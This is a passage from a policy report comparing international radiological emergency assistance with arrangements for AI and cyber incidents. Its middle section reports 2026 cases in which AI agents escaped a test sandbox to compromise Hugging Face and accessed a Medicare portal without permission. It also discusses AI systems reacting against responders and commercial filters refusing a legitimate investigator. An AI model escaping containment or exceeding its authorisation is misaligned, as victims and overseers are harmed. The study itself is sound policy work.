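The Emirates may not have needed a team. They joined the Convention in 1987 and were one of two countries that registered new or updated capabilities in RANET in 2024. The training Grossi described was arguably the most successful kind of help in this case, although it took place before the emergency and no count of missions would include it.

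### Iran: no known request

It is unclear whether Iran asked for emergency help after the attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025 or during the conflict that began in 2026. Grossi discussed both in his June 2026 statement but mentioned no such request. He also mentioned none at a special session of the Board on 2 March 2026. At that time, the IAEA's emergency centre was trying to contact Iran's nuclear regulator and had received no answer (IAEA, 2026).

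At that point the agency had no sign that the latest attacks had damaged any Iranian nuclear installation, and countries bordering Iran had measured no unusual radiation. So there may have been no need to request assistance. But Grossi warned that he couldn't rule out a release serious enough to require evacuating areas as large as major cities. Nobody was answering the telephone that week, and a call would have been the first step in the normal procedure if a release had happened.

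Grossi noted that the conflict had limited communications, which could explain the silence. Iran might also not have wanted foreign experts near the sites. Inspectors had been unable to visit the facilities attacked in June 2025 for almost a year, and a team measuring contamination there could learn things about the missing uranium that Iran preferred to keep private. The Convention's confidentiality rules are supposed to make such a visit acceptable, but a government at war may not want to rely on them.

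The agency carried out a routine inspection at the Bushehr power plant around the start of June 2026, but this is weak evidence of whether Iran would have accepted emergency help. There could also have been an undisclosed request, because RANET's procedures let a state keep its request confidential.

### Which emergencies lead to requests

Lost radioactive sources and radiation injuries are the most common reasons for a request. They account for the three missions in 2012 and all four accidents described above. This is partly because these accidents can happen in any country with a hospital or a construction industry, but few countries have the specialists to deal with them.

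Asking for help with a lost source is probably also less politically risky than asking for help with a damaged reactor. A damaged reactor may threaten a national industry and reveal a military secret, while a lost source is embarrassing but rarely does either. States that own reactors are also more likely to have specialists and well-equipped allies, so they have less need for the IAEA's network in the emergencies that worry the public most.

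These are tendencies drawn from a small sample. Ukraine owns reactors but has asked for a great deal of help. It needed more kinds of help than Japan did, and for much longer, and an international body's presence had a value that no single ally could provide. The famous cases are also not a random selection, because the agency and the states involved chose to publish detailed accounts of them, while a mission that achieved little may have left no public record.

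### How quickly help arrives

In the well-documented cases, experts usually arrived within days of a request, and most of the delay came before the request was made. In Goiânia, about two weeks passed before anyone identified the caesium. Georgia requested help about a month after the men in Lia were exposed, and Panama did so most of a year after the first overdoses. The victims might have fared much better if a doctor had recognised a radiation burn or a physicist had checked the computer's calculations by hand, while flying experts in faster would have made little difference.

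Work on the ground can also be slow. The recovery at Lia took place about a month after Georgia asked for help, because the team first had to plan the operation, obtain a suitable shielded container and reach a snowy forest with poor roads. The date the danger ends is therefore a more useful measure of speed than the date experts arrive, but governments report it less consistently.

Communication tests also provide some evidence on speed. In these tests, the IAEA sends a message to national contact points and asks them to confirm it. In 2022, 49% did so, compared with 51% in 2023 and 42% in 2024. The agency described the first two figures as confirmations on its emergency website and the third as including other channels such as email and fax, so the three may not be fully comparable. An office that ignores a test might still answer a real alarm. The results are still worrying, because the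 Convention requires these contact points to be available continuously and fewer than half confirmed in two of the three years.

The record of exercises is more encouraging. In 2024 the IAEA held three that tested requests and offers of assistance; 35 states took part in two of them and 22 in the other. In the twelve months to June 2025 it ran thirteen international exercises of all kinds. The largest, hosted by Romania in June 2025, lasted 36 hours and simulated a severe accident at the Cernavodă power plant. Field teams from Bulgaria, Canada, France, Israel, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States practised measuring radiation in response to a simulated Romanian request, and the IAEA coordinated monitoring on the ground and from the air.

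The exercise is good evidence that eight national teams can work under one plan, but weak evidence of how fast they would arrive, because the host had invited them in advance and the agency had held six preparatory meetings with Romania, Bulgaria and Moldova during 2024. In a real accident, governments would have to find the people, agree the terms and arrange the flights all at once, perhaps while worrying about fallout on their own territory.

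The national authorities responsible for the two conventions met in June 2024 and discussed the effectiveness of assistance action plans as one of several areas that needed continuous improvement.

### Why the number of missions is low

The simplest explanation for how little the arrangements have been used is that serious radiation emergencies are rare. The agency learns of hundreds of events in some years, but these include earthquakes that damaged nothing nuclear and reports that may be false. In 2015 it took action in only about one in nine of the events it knew about. Most countries have probably also learned from earlier accidents. For example, a hospital that has tightened its controls on old radiotherapy machines may never need a foreign search team.

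This can't be the whole explanation, because some states doubt their own ability to cope. States can rate their emergency arrangements in an IAEA database, where medical response was one of the lowest-scoring areas in 2023 and staffing for response organisations was one of the two weakest in 2024. A country weak in both areas would seem a likely candidate for outside help in an accident. If it doesn't ask, it may not know how to, or it may not want other governments to know about the accident.

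Some emergencies also never reach the officials who could request assistance. A person with a radiation burn may see several doctors who don't consider radiation, and then recover or die without a diagnosis. Nobody knows how common this is. It is most likely in countries with few specialists, which would benefit most from assistance.

The other major gap in the figures is direct help between governments, which Fukushima shows can be extensive. Help from another hospital, or from the company that made a machine, may be even harder to track. A government that relies on these channels may get better help faster than the agency could have arranged, so using them does not mean it ignored the international system.

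The number of missions is therefore a poor measure of whether the arrangements are worth having. A fire brigade that is seldom called out may still be worth having, particularly if it spends the rest of its time training people to prevent fires. Individual cases are stronger evidence. Foreign specialists helped Georgia recover two sources that could have injured more people, and Chile's patient received treatment that very few hospitals offered. In each case, somebody had to recognise the problem and a government had to be willing to ask for help.

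## How would helping in an AI emergency differ from helping in a radiological one?

In the radiological cases, most of the delay came before anyone recognised the problem. Much the same happened in two AI incidents in mid-2026, when OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' computers without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps. Neither incident did enough damage to count as a national emergency, and neither seems to have led one government to ask another for help. But both are unusually well documented and give some idea of what helpers would have to do.

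### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between the 11th and the 13th. They were trying to solve the test, and nobody at OpenAI had intended them to attack anyone.

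Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that its own monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the break-in. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell from the attacker's behaviour that an autonomous system was responsible, but it did not know which model this was or who was running it.

Few victims would have as much AI expertise as Hugging Face, and it still needed help. It hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. When it tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

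OpenAI had the missing information without realising it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI began investigating an alert on its own network, and it found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored with another company. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face learned who was responsible a week after the break-in ended, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

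OpenAI might have prevented the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

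Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it by 12 August, while reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened next:

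- On 10 September, OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tip-offs.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, Services Australia's staff see the email in their daily check.
- On 15 September, they confirm the security flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is the country's digital intelligence agency, and take the portal offline.
- On 16 September, the ASD contacts OpenAI's Australian team.
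- On 19 September, the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

The evidence was split between OpenAI, which had the record of what its agent did, and Services Australia, which searched its own server logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. The agency's staff could confirm the flaw and close the portal themselves, but they needed OpenAI to explain the agent's behaviour. The ASD helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco for five days later.

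At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also said the company had learned that it was better to warn people even when it had only partial information. OpenAI now seems able to do this. Kwon told the hearing that it monitors its models live during tests, and that this had let it inform the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

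It is less clear why the government's own systems missed the agent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported in September that an official investigation would examine this. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One recommendation is to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that nobody intended, within a fixed time. Such a requirement would be closer to the Notification Convention than to the Assistance Convention.

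### What an AI emergency team might do

The steps the two companies and Services Australia took suggest six tasks for a foreign team. Most have a rough equivalent in radiological work.

| Task | In the 2026 incidents | Nearest radiological task |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that an AI system is the cause | Hugging Face inferred it from the pattern of the attack | Identify the radioactive material |
| Find where the system runs | Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their records | Search for the source |
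| Preserve evidence | OpenAI kept the files that its agents had stored elsewhere | Collect and label samples |
| Isolate machines | Services Australia took the portal offline | Close off a contaminated street |
| Restore services | Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials | Decontaminate buildings |
| Advise on shutting down a data centre | Neither incident required it | Advise the operator of a damaged reactor |

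A government can start protecting its networks before it knows whether an AI system is attacking them, but its next steps depend on whether one is. If an AI system is responsible, copies may be running elsewhere, and a company may be able to stop it immediately.

The system can be hard to find because an attack may seem to come from an address that belongs to someone else. OpenAI's agents worked partly through accounts and applications hosted by other companies. A team that traced the attack to one of those companies and had its machines switched off would have stopped some of the activity but left the models running.

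Preserving evidence can conflict with restoring services, because the quickest way to make an infected machine safe is often to wipe and rebuild it, which destroys traces of the attack. In the Hugging Face case, the preserved files connected the two investigations, so a team that had cleaned up too quickly might never have learned where the attack came from. A foreign team could copy the disks first, if the host can accept the delay.

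How hard it is to decide to isolate a machine depends on what the machine does. Executives at Services Australia discussed the effects of taking the portal offline and then agreed to do it. That decision can't have been very difficult, because the portal mainly served researchers. Taking a hospital's patient records offline would be a much harder decision, and one that a foreign team should probably not make.

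Shutting down an entire data centre would be the most drastic step. OpenAI was able to stop particular jobs instead, but this took nine days, even though it owned the models and had every reason to find them. It blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the family of experimental models had stopped, and the company had locked away the models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since identified.

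A foreign team would know much less about the building and its customers. It could still tell the host government which machines to disconnect first, what evidence a power cut would erase and whether cutting the power was likely to work. If the nuclear rules applied, the host government would decide what to do.

### Speed and distance

A lost caesium source stays dangerous for decades, so a team that arrives after five days can still help by finding it. An AI system might do most of its damage before a government has formally requested help. According to official Australian guidance, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), attackers who use AI may develop ways to exploit a flaw within hours and target many victims at once. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through several groups of machines in one weekend, and the Medicare agent seems to have entered and left the portal within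 about an hour.

Assistance could still arrive in time to be useful. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email, so it would have made little difference whether a team took one day or five. Much of the work also comes after the attack, when victims have to work out what the intruder took, replace credentials and rebuild machines. The comparison with nuclear assistance therefore still holds, but some clauses of an agreement would have to change to allow a faster response. States would need to answer requests within hours and settle most of the terms in advance, so that helpers could start before anyone signs a plan.

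Attacks on many countries at once would be a more serious problem, because a government with a good team might need it at home just when other countries were asking for it. A large reactor accident could also keep neighbouring countries' teams busy, but teams on other continents would normally still be free.

Distance would matter less in an AI emergency than in a radiological one. Someone has to search a scrapyard for a radioactive source in person, but an analyst abroad can read a copied log as well as one on site. RANET already has a category for remote assistance, which would probably be the usual kind in an AI emergency. Not having to travel would partly make up for the lack of time.

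Article 3 of the Assistance Convention does not specify who directs experts working from abroad, which matters when help is remote. An analyst abroad with an administrator's password could shut down the host's payment system by mistake. This gap can be addressed in the drafting of an AI assistance agreement, which would need to state who directs that analyst, whose law applies and who can cut off the access. Some people would still have to travel, because remote helpers lose access to a machine when it is disconnected from the internet.

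Some hosts may not want to send their data abroad. Hugging Face considered it an advantage that its analysis kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, on its own computers.

### Copies, and an adversary that reacts

The danger from the two strontium sources at Lia ended once the Georgian team put them into a shielded container. An AI model, however, is a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run another copy. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024), who want to govern AI partly by controlling advanced chips, accept that releasing a model's weights poses a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. A radioactive cloud also crosses borders, but it thins out as it spreads, whereas a copied model is as capable as the original.

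The most serious problem for the comparison is that copies of an AI model can run in many countries at once. A state can invite a team only onto its own territory, so the team can't end the emergency if copies are running in ten other countries. It can still help the host protect itself, as radiological teams can in a state downwind of another country's reactor. In both 2026 incidents, the agents belonged to one company that could turn them off. When one operator controls the model like this, the agreement would mainly need a way to coordinate requests from several states. But the comparison fails for removing the cause of the emergency if the model is circulating freely.

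An AI system that was trying to continue its task, or a person directing it, might also react to the helpers in ways that caesium can't, such as by reading their emails or changing methods when they disconnected a machine. When Hugging Face was attacked, it had to separate real damage from decoy activity, and the attacker moved its control channels around on public services.

RANET's rules for changing an assistance action plan would be clumsy in this situation. An AI team would need more freedom to change its methods within tasks the host had approved, and a way to communicate without relying on the host's compromised network. Both needs could be met by changing clauses in the existing arrangements. Nuclear emergencies can also involve an adversary, since a thief who still has a radioactive source may move it when he hears a search team is coming. But the police can pursue the thief while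 the specialists look for the source. In an AI emergency, the same few people might have to do both jobs.

### Companies and rival governments

RANET is a network of governments, but the most useful helper in both incidents would have been OpenAI. According to Information Age's report of the hearing, the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misaligned behaviour, using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. It had also informed over 100 organisations of incidents. Few governments could afford a comparable search, and none could do it without the company's data.

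A nuclear plant's operator also knows its reactor better than any visiting expert. But the operator normally works under a licence from the state that needs help and can't easily ignore its regulator, while an AI developer may be on another continent. Even the ASD, backed by a wealthy country and close US ally, had to schedule a call with the developer in San Francisco for the following week.

Companies can volunteer help through RANET, but RANET has no way to obtain evidence from a company that doesn't want to share it. An AI assistance agreement would need the developer's home state to require cooperation, or the company itself to promise it in advance. This would change only one clause, but the agreement might achieve very little without it.

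The company may also have caused the emergency, which would give it an interest in how others see what happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what its agents had done. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier warning signs, though OpenAI described some of those signs in its own report. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). A government might reasonably want the company's help and still want a foreign team that doesn't work for the company.

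Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle in an AI emergency than in a radiological one when the governments involved distrust each other. A team working inside a government's network learns where the network is weak, which its own government could exploit later, whereas a team surveying a contaminated market learns almost nothing it could use against the host. The helpers would also reveal to the host how they detect intruders. Article 6 of the Assistance Convention forbids the helping government from exploiting confidential information in this way, but no one can check whether an engineer passes on what she remembers once she is home.

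Between rivals, the risk of spying probably makes the nuclear comparison fail for any task that requires access to important networks. Ding's findings on nuclear safety cooperation suggest the same. The nuclear arrangements also carry this risk, but most requests concern hospitals and scrapyards, where there is little to spy on. In an AI emergency, helpers would routinely need sensitive access.

Rivals could still give each other some help without opening their networks. One government can send another a list of the addresses an attacker is using, or stop a system running on its own territory. Friendly governments could do much more, and the way they already help each other after cyberattacks may be a better guide here than RANET.

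### The wider argument about nuclear analogies

Many writers reject nuclear models for AI altogether. Critics cited in Hatz's review argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They also argue that governments don't agree about the risks of AI as they did about the risks of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Several conclude that no existing institution should serve as a direct template, and would instead combine parts of different ones.

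The first objection applies more to weapons treaties than to emergency assistance. The Assistance Convention mostly deals with radioactive sources, which thousands of hospitals and engineering firms own for ordinary purposes. These owners are still a much smaller and better-defined group than AI users, but they resemble AI users more than a handful of nuclear-armed states do.

The disagreement about risk matters more. States don't need to agree on AI's long-term dangers to help each other with one failing system, but they do need to agree that the failure is an emergency. Even one government can find this difficult. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called it "relatively minor" (as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) but also "utterly unacceptable". Radiation doses can be measured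 in established units, but states drafting an AI assistance agreement would have to invent criteria for when it applies.

One reply to the critics is that AI depends on physical infrastructure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training the most advanced models takes huge, visible and expensive data centres, so international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies. He also argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

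Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Even if neither happens, his argument is less useful for emergencies than for regulation, because it concerns training a model, and running one takes far less equipment. Hugging Face ran a capable model on its own infrastructure during an incident, and an attacker could do the same. The concentration of computing power would help a foreign team mainly when the system was running in one of the large data centres.

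Baker (2023), as summarised by Hatz, thinks that checking compliance with AI treaties could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control, if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods early. His argument matters less for assistance, since helpers don't have to check compliance.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. Researchers can take concepts for describing AI from nuclear history and learn from its failed approaches, and the history makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that a nuclear policy doesn't work for AI is also useful.

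This is true, but we could learn something from the failure of almost any comparison, so the reply doesn't show that the nuclear arrangements are a good template. Hatz also selected works that use the nuclear domain to draw lessons for AI, which probably leaves out many authors who saw no point in trying. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in one of those works, the early attempts to control nuclear technology are a single case. The assistance arrangements have a longer, though patchy, record.

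### How similar the helpers' problems are

Radiological emergencies often start with an unknown cause, as they did in Goiânia and Panama, so they differ less from a chaotic AI incident than it can seem. Something like the IAEA's assessment missions would suit a government whose networks were failing for reasons it didn't understand.

Specialists are scarce in both fields. Even a country with many experts may lack the particular one it needs, so a register of names and skills would be useful in AI emergencies, as it is in radiological ones.

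The Medicare breach also shows that a government can be as unprepared for an AI incident as for a radiological one, where many of the nuclear authorities' contact points fail to confirm the IAEA's test messages. Services Australia checked its mailbox for security warnings once a day, and nobody there thought to involve the country's AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser asked about it. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) had found in June 2024 that the agency's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents were only "partly effective". After the breach, the rapid review told the agencies responsible for national crisis plans to consider how AI might affect the hazards in those plans, and to report by the end of 2026.

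These similarities support copying the parts of the nuclear system that deal with confusion: a contact point that is always staffed, a broker who knows which specialists are available, and permission to ask for help before knowing exactly what is wrong. They support copying the rest less strongly. Once somebody suspects radiation, a cheap detector can usually confirm it within minutes, and the physics of the source will be the same next year. By contrast, Hugging Face had excellent logs and its own AI experts but could not identify the model until another company found the stolen credentials.

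## What does emergency help after cyberattacks show?

Governments already help each other after cyberattacks, which is the nearest existing test of whether the nuclear assistance model can work for computer emergencies. They do several of the jobs an AI emergency team would do, such as tracing an intruder, preserving evidence and restoring services. No worldwide treaty like the Assistance Convention covers this work, and states rely on a voluntary United Nations norm, a regional European Union scheme and much improvisation.

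### The UN norm and its list of contacts

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under one norm, states should respond to "appropriate requests for assistance" from a state whose critical infrastructure, such as its power grid or hospitals, is under attack. This resembles the nuclear duty to answer a request promptly, because a state can satisfy either one by refusing. But the norm isn't legally binding, and each state judges for itself whether a request is appropriate.

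States should also respond to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity coming from their own territory. The Assistance Convention has no such rule, so it doesn't require a state to answer a neighbour's request to shut down a damaged reactor. If an AI system in a foreign data centre were attacking a state's networks, asking the host state to stop it at the source could help more than a visiting team.

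In 2021 another group of experts added guidance on the norm, saying that a state that receives a request should offer whatever help it can reasonably provide. The experts thought common templates for requests and replies would save time, but left it to states whether to develop them.

The UN opened a global directory of contact points in May 2024. Each state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and by the end of the year more than 100 of the UN's 193 members had named someone. The UN's disarmament office runs the directory and sends test messages to the contacts. It is unclear how often governments have used it during a real attack, because they write to each other directly.

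The working group that created the directory also asked UN staff to prepare an optional template for messages between contacts. A detailed request form like RANET's would be of little use, because the UN keeps no register of cyber teams and has no official who matches requests with offers. A government that finds the right contact still has to persuade that person's government to help.

### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

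The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) established the closest equivalent of RANET for cyberattacks, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. The main difference is that the Reserve consists of private companies that the EU hires to respond to serious incidents, whereas RANET mostly lists government teams.

Under Article 14 of the Act, the users are the member states' cyber crisis authorities and computer emergency teams, the team that protects EU institutions, and similar bodies in some non-EU countries. A hospital under attack can't apply for help directly, so its national authority has to apply on its behalf, as in the nuclear system.

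A member state can ask for help only if an incident is "significant" or "large-scale", and it can use the help only for organisations in critical sectors. Eunews' *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a significant incident as one that causes major disruption, significant financial losses or substantial harm, and a large-scale incident as one that affects several member states and exceeds what one country can handle.

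Under Article 15, the request must describe the affected organisation, the likely impact, the service the authority wants and what the authority has already done to limit the damage. The authority must first have taken "all appropriate measures". The Assistance Convention has no such condition, and a state can ask for help before it knows what it needs. The EU's rule discourages governments from using the Reserve to avoid paying for their own defences, but it could disadvantage a small country whose staff don't yet understand the attack.

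The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the Reserve under an agreement that the European Commission announced in August 2025 (*ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). ENISA must answer a member state within 48 hours, which is stricter than the nuclear duty to reply "promptly", with no deadline. But 48 hours is still a long time when an attack can spread through a network in a weekend. The deadline also covers only the answer. For the help itself, the Act requires each company to be able to start "within a short timeframe", which it doesn't specify.

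If several requests arrive together, ENISA and the Commission rank them by factors such as the severity of the incident, the kind of organisation affected and the risk of the attack spreading across borders. If requests rank equally, those from member states take priority. The nuclear rules contain no such ranking, but one would be more useful if AI systems attacked many countries at once.

The Commission is contributing €36 million to the Reserve from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. That is less than 3% of the programme's cybersecurity budget for 2021–27. The EU can reserve companies' time in advance, and according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025), users can convert unused expert days into help with preventing and preparing for incidents. A company in the Reserve therefore has a customer whether or not an incident occurs, whereas states in RANET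 pay to keep their teams ready.

### What the companies must accept

To join, a company must show that its staff are competent and independent, that it can protect confidential evidence and that its management structure is unlikely to create conflicts of interest. It also needs experience of similar work for national authorities or critical industries, and its staff need security clearance if a member state requires it. RANET's reviews of registered teams are voluntary, so on paper the EU checks its responders more carefully.

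Each job needs an agreement between the company and the authority that asked for help, and the organisation under attack can also sign. ENISA writes the template for these agreements. The Act has no general rule on who directs the responders, unlike the Assistance Convention (Article 3), so the agreement has to specify who can order them to disconnect a server and who can overrule them.

The contract must also cover liability. Under Article 16(7), the Commission, ENISA and the user bear no contractual liability for damage that the services cause to third parties. This nearly reverses the nuclear default, under which the host takes over claims against its helpers. If a responder accidentally wiped a hospital's backups, the hospital couldn't rely on a contract to recover its losses from the government that requested the help. It might have a claim against the responder's company, depending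 on the agreement and national law.

The Act also gives the responders no immunity from arrest or legal proceedings, but companies have joined anyway. They can insure themselves and charge more to cover the legal risk, which a government lending two technicians for free can't easily do.

Within two months after the help ends, the user must send a summary of the results and lessons to the Commission, ENISA and the EU's two networks of national cyber authorities. This spreads the lessons further than RANET's confidential reports do, though still only among officials.

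### Countries outside the EU

A non-EU country can use the Reserve only if it has joined the Digital Europe Programme through an agreement that covers the Reserve. It must then give the Commission information about its cyber defences and update it at least once a year. The Commission checks whether the country is keeping to the agreement, whether it has prepared adequately, and whether helping would fit the EU's "policy towards and overall relations with that country".

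If the answers are satisfactory, the Commission proposes an authorisation to the Council, where the member states' governments decide. The Council can authorise support for up to a year at a time and withdraw it whenever relations change.

Moldova was the first country to complete this procedure. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1458* (2025) authorised support for one year from 14 July 2025. The Council's reasons included Russian cyberattacks on Moldova's infrastructure and elections, Moldova's progress towards EU membership and the risk of an attack there spreading into the EU.

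Ukraine waited longer, although Russian cyberattacks had accompanied the full-scale invasion from the start. The draft decision to authorise support was dated 18 May 2026 (Pisonero Hernández, *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*), and the Council had approved it by 15 June (European Commission, *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks*, 2026). Four weeks is quick for the Council but would be too slow during an attack, so a country has to qualify before it needs help.

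The Assistance Convention has nothing like this political test, so the IAEA must pass on a request from any party, however unpopular its government.

### Has anyone used the Reserve?

One deployment is on record, with little detail. Pup writes in *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova's 2025 Elections* that the EU sent a team from the Reserve at the Moldovan government's request before the parliamentary elections of 28 September 2025. She says the team worked on incident response and helped protect critical infrastructure, but doesn't say who was on it or which systems it could enter.

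It is somewhat uncertain whether the deployment happened, because ENISA had taken charge of the Reserve only a month earlier, and Digital Watch's *ENISA takes charge of new EU Cybersecurity Reserve operations* reported that the Reserve was expected to be fully operational by the end of 2025. Part of it could have been ready early, though. Pisonero Hernández reported in May 2026 that Moldova was the only non-EU country to have "benefited" from the Reserve, which could mean that Moldova received a deployment or only that it had the right to ask for one.

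It is also hard to tell what the team achieved. On election day, attackers flooded Moldovan sites with traffic. The authorities responded by blocking an entire hosting platform, which took about 4,000 websites offline, but the vote went ahead. Nobody has published enough to show whether the outcome would have been worse without the foreign experts.

ENISA told Agence Europe that it couldn't disclose which services it had provided or to whom. A member state could therefore have used the Reserve several times without the public knowing. In early November 2026, after a wave of attacks on refrigeration systems, EU bodies jointly told organisations to follow the latest security advice. WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) mentions no request to the Reserve, but given ENISA's secrecy, this is weak evidence that nobody made one.

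The EU first tested the Reserve on 10 and 11 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks*. The exercise simulated simultaneous attacks on ports and railways across Europe.

### Albania, 2022

The two best-known emergencies of recent years happened before the Reserve existed. On 15 July 2022, attackers hit the Albanian government with software that encrypts and erases files, and the government shut down its online services to contain the damage. Albania had recently moved most public services online, so people couldn't apply for ordinary documents.

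The government brought in Microsoft's incident response team to lead the investigation, and the American FBI also helped. Investigators traced the attack to Iran and found that the intruders had been inside the network for about fourteen months. Much as in the radiological cases, recognising the problem took far longer than getting help. Microsoft estimated that the destructive software had affected less than a tenth of the government's systems.

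The intruders had entered through a flaw in a Microsoft product that the government hadn't updated, although a fix had been available since 2019. Albania was in effect relying on the software's maker to explain how someone had broken into it. Microsoft knew the product better than anyone and publicly reported the flaw's role, but its involvement shows how hard it can be to find an expert with no stake in the findings.

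Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran on 7 September. Within days, a new attack disrupted the police system that records people crossing the border, even though American experts had been in the country for weeks.

A team from US Cyber Command, the part of the American military that operates in computer networks, then spent about three months looking for intruders. Albania had invited the team and chose which networks it could search, while American officers commanded its members. This division of control is close to the nuclear one. The team gave Albania its findings and also learned about Iranian methods, knowledge the United States could use to defend its own networks.

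### Costa Rica, 2022

Help for Costa Rica was more scattered. In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into the finance ministry's computers, encrypted them and demanded money. Attacks on more than twenty other public bodies followed. The government refused to pay. A new president declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office.

Spain supplied Costa Rica with software to stop the malicious program from running on other machines. The United States, Israel and several companies, including Microsoft, gave technical help. Costa Rica's science and technology ministry coordinated the response. Much less is public about which networks the foreign helpers could enter than in Albania's case.

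The tax and customs systems didn't return until June. On 31 May, while helpers were still working on the first attack, a different group attacked the public health service, which had to take its patient records offline. Software from Spain could reach many machines at once without anyone needing a visa, but local people still had to install it and rebuild the damaged systems.

### A team of government experts in Moldova

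Some EU states also staff Cyber Rapid Response Teams with their own people as part of their defence cooperation. In 2024 Moldova's government information technology service asked for one during the first round of the presidential election and a referendum on joining the EU. Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania sent experts to Chisinau in two teams with different tasks, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence.

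Moldova gave the visiting experts considerable access. L24's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team (CRRT) concludes deployment*, which reprints the ministry's statement, describes them and their Moldovan counterparts checking hardware and running penetration tests on government services. In a penetration test, experts try to break into a system to find its weak points, so the visitors left knowing how someone could attack parts of the Moldovan state.

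This was the teams' second mission to Moldova, so Pup's claim that the EU first sent cyber experts to a candidate country in 2025 is true only if one excludes teams belonging to its member states. The mission was also more a precaution than a rescue. The statement says the experts monitored the vote but names no attack they stopped.

### Getting equipment past the border

A team that arrives after a disaster may need an import permit for its satellite terminals and a licence for its radios. The Tampere Convention of 1998 deals with these requirements. It covers telecommunications help after disasters, including those caused by human activity, and defines telecommunication resources to include people and information as well as equipment.

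Under Article 9, states must, when possible and in line with their own law, reduce the barriers to such help. The article names limits on importing equipment, on using it or a radio frequency, and on the movement of the people who operate it. It also suggests remedies:

- clearing equipment before a disaster;
- accepting another country's approval of a device;
- speeding up the review of applications;
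- waiving rules temporarily.

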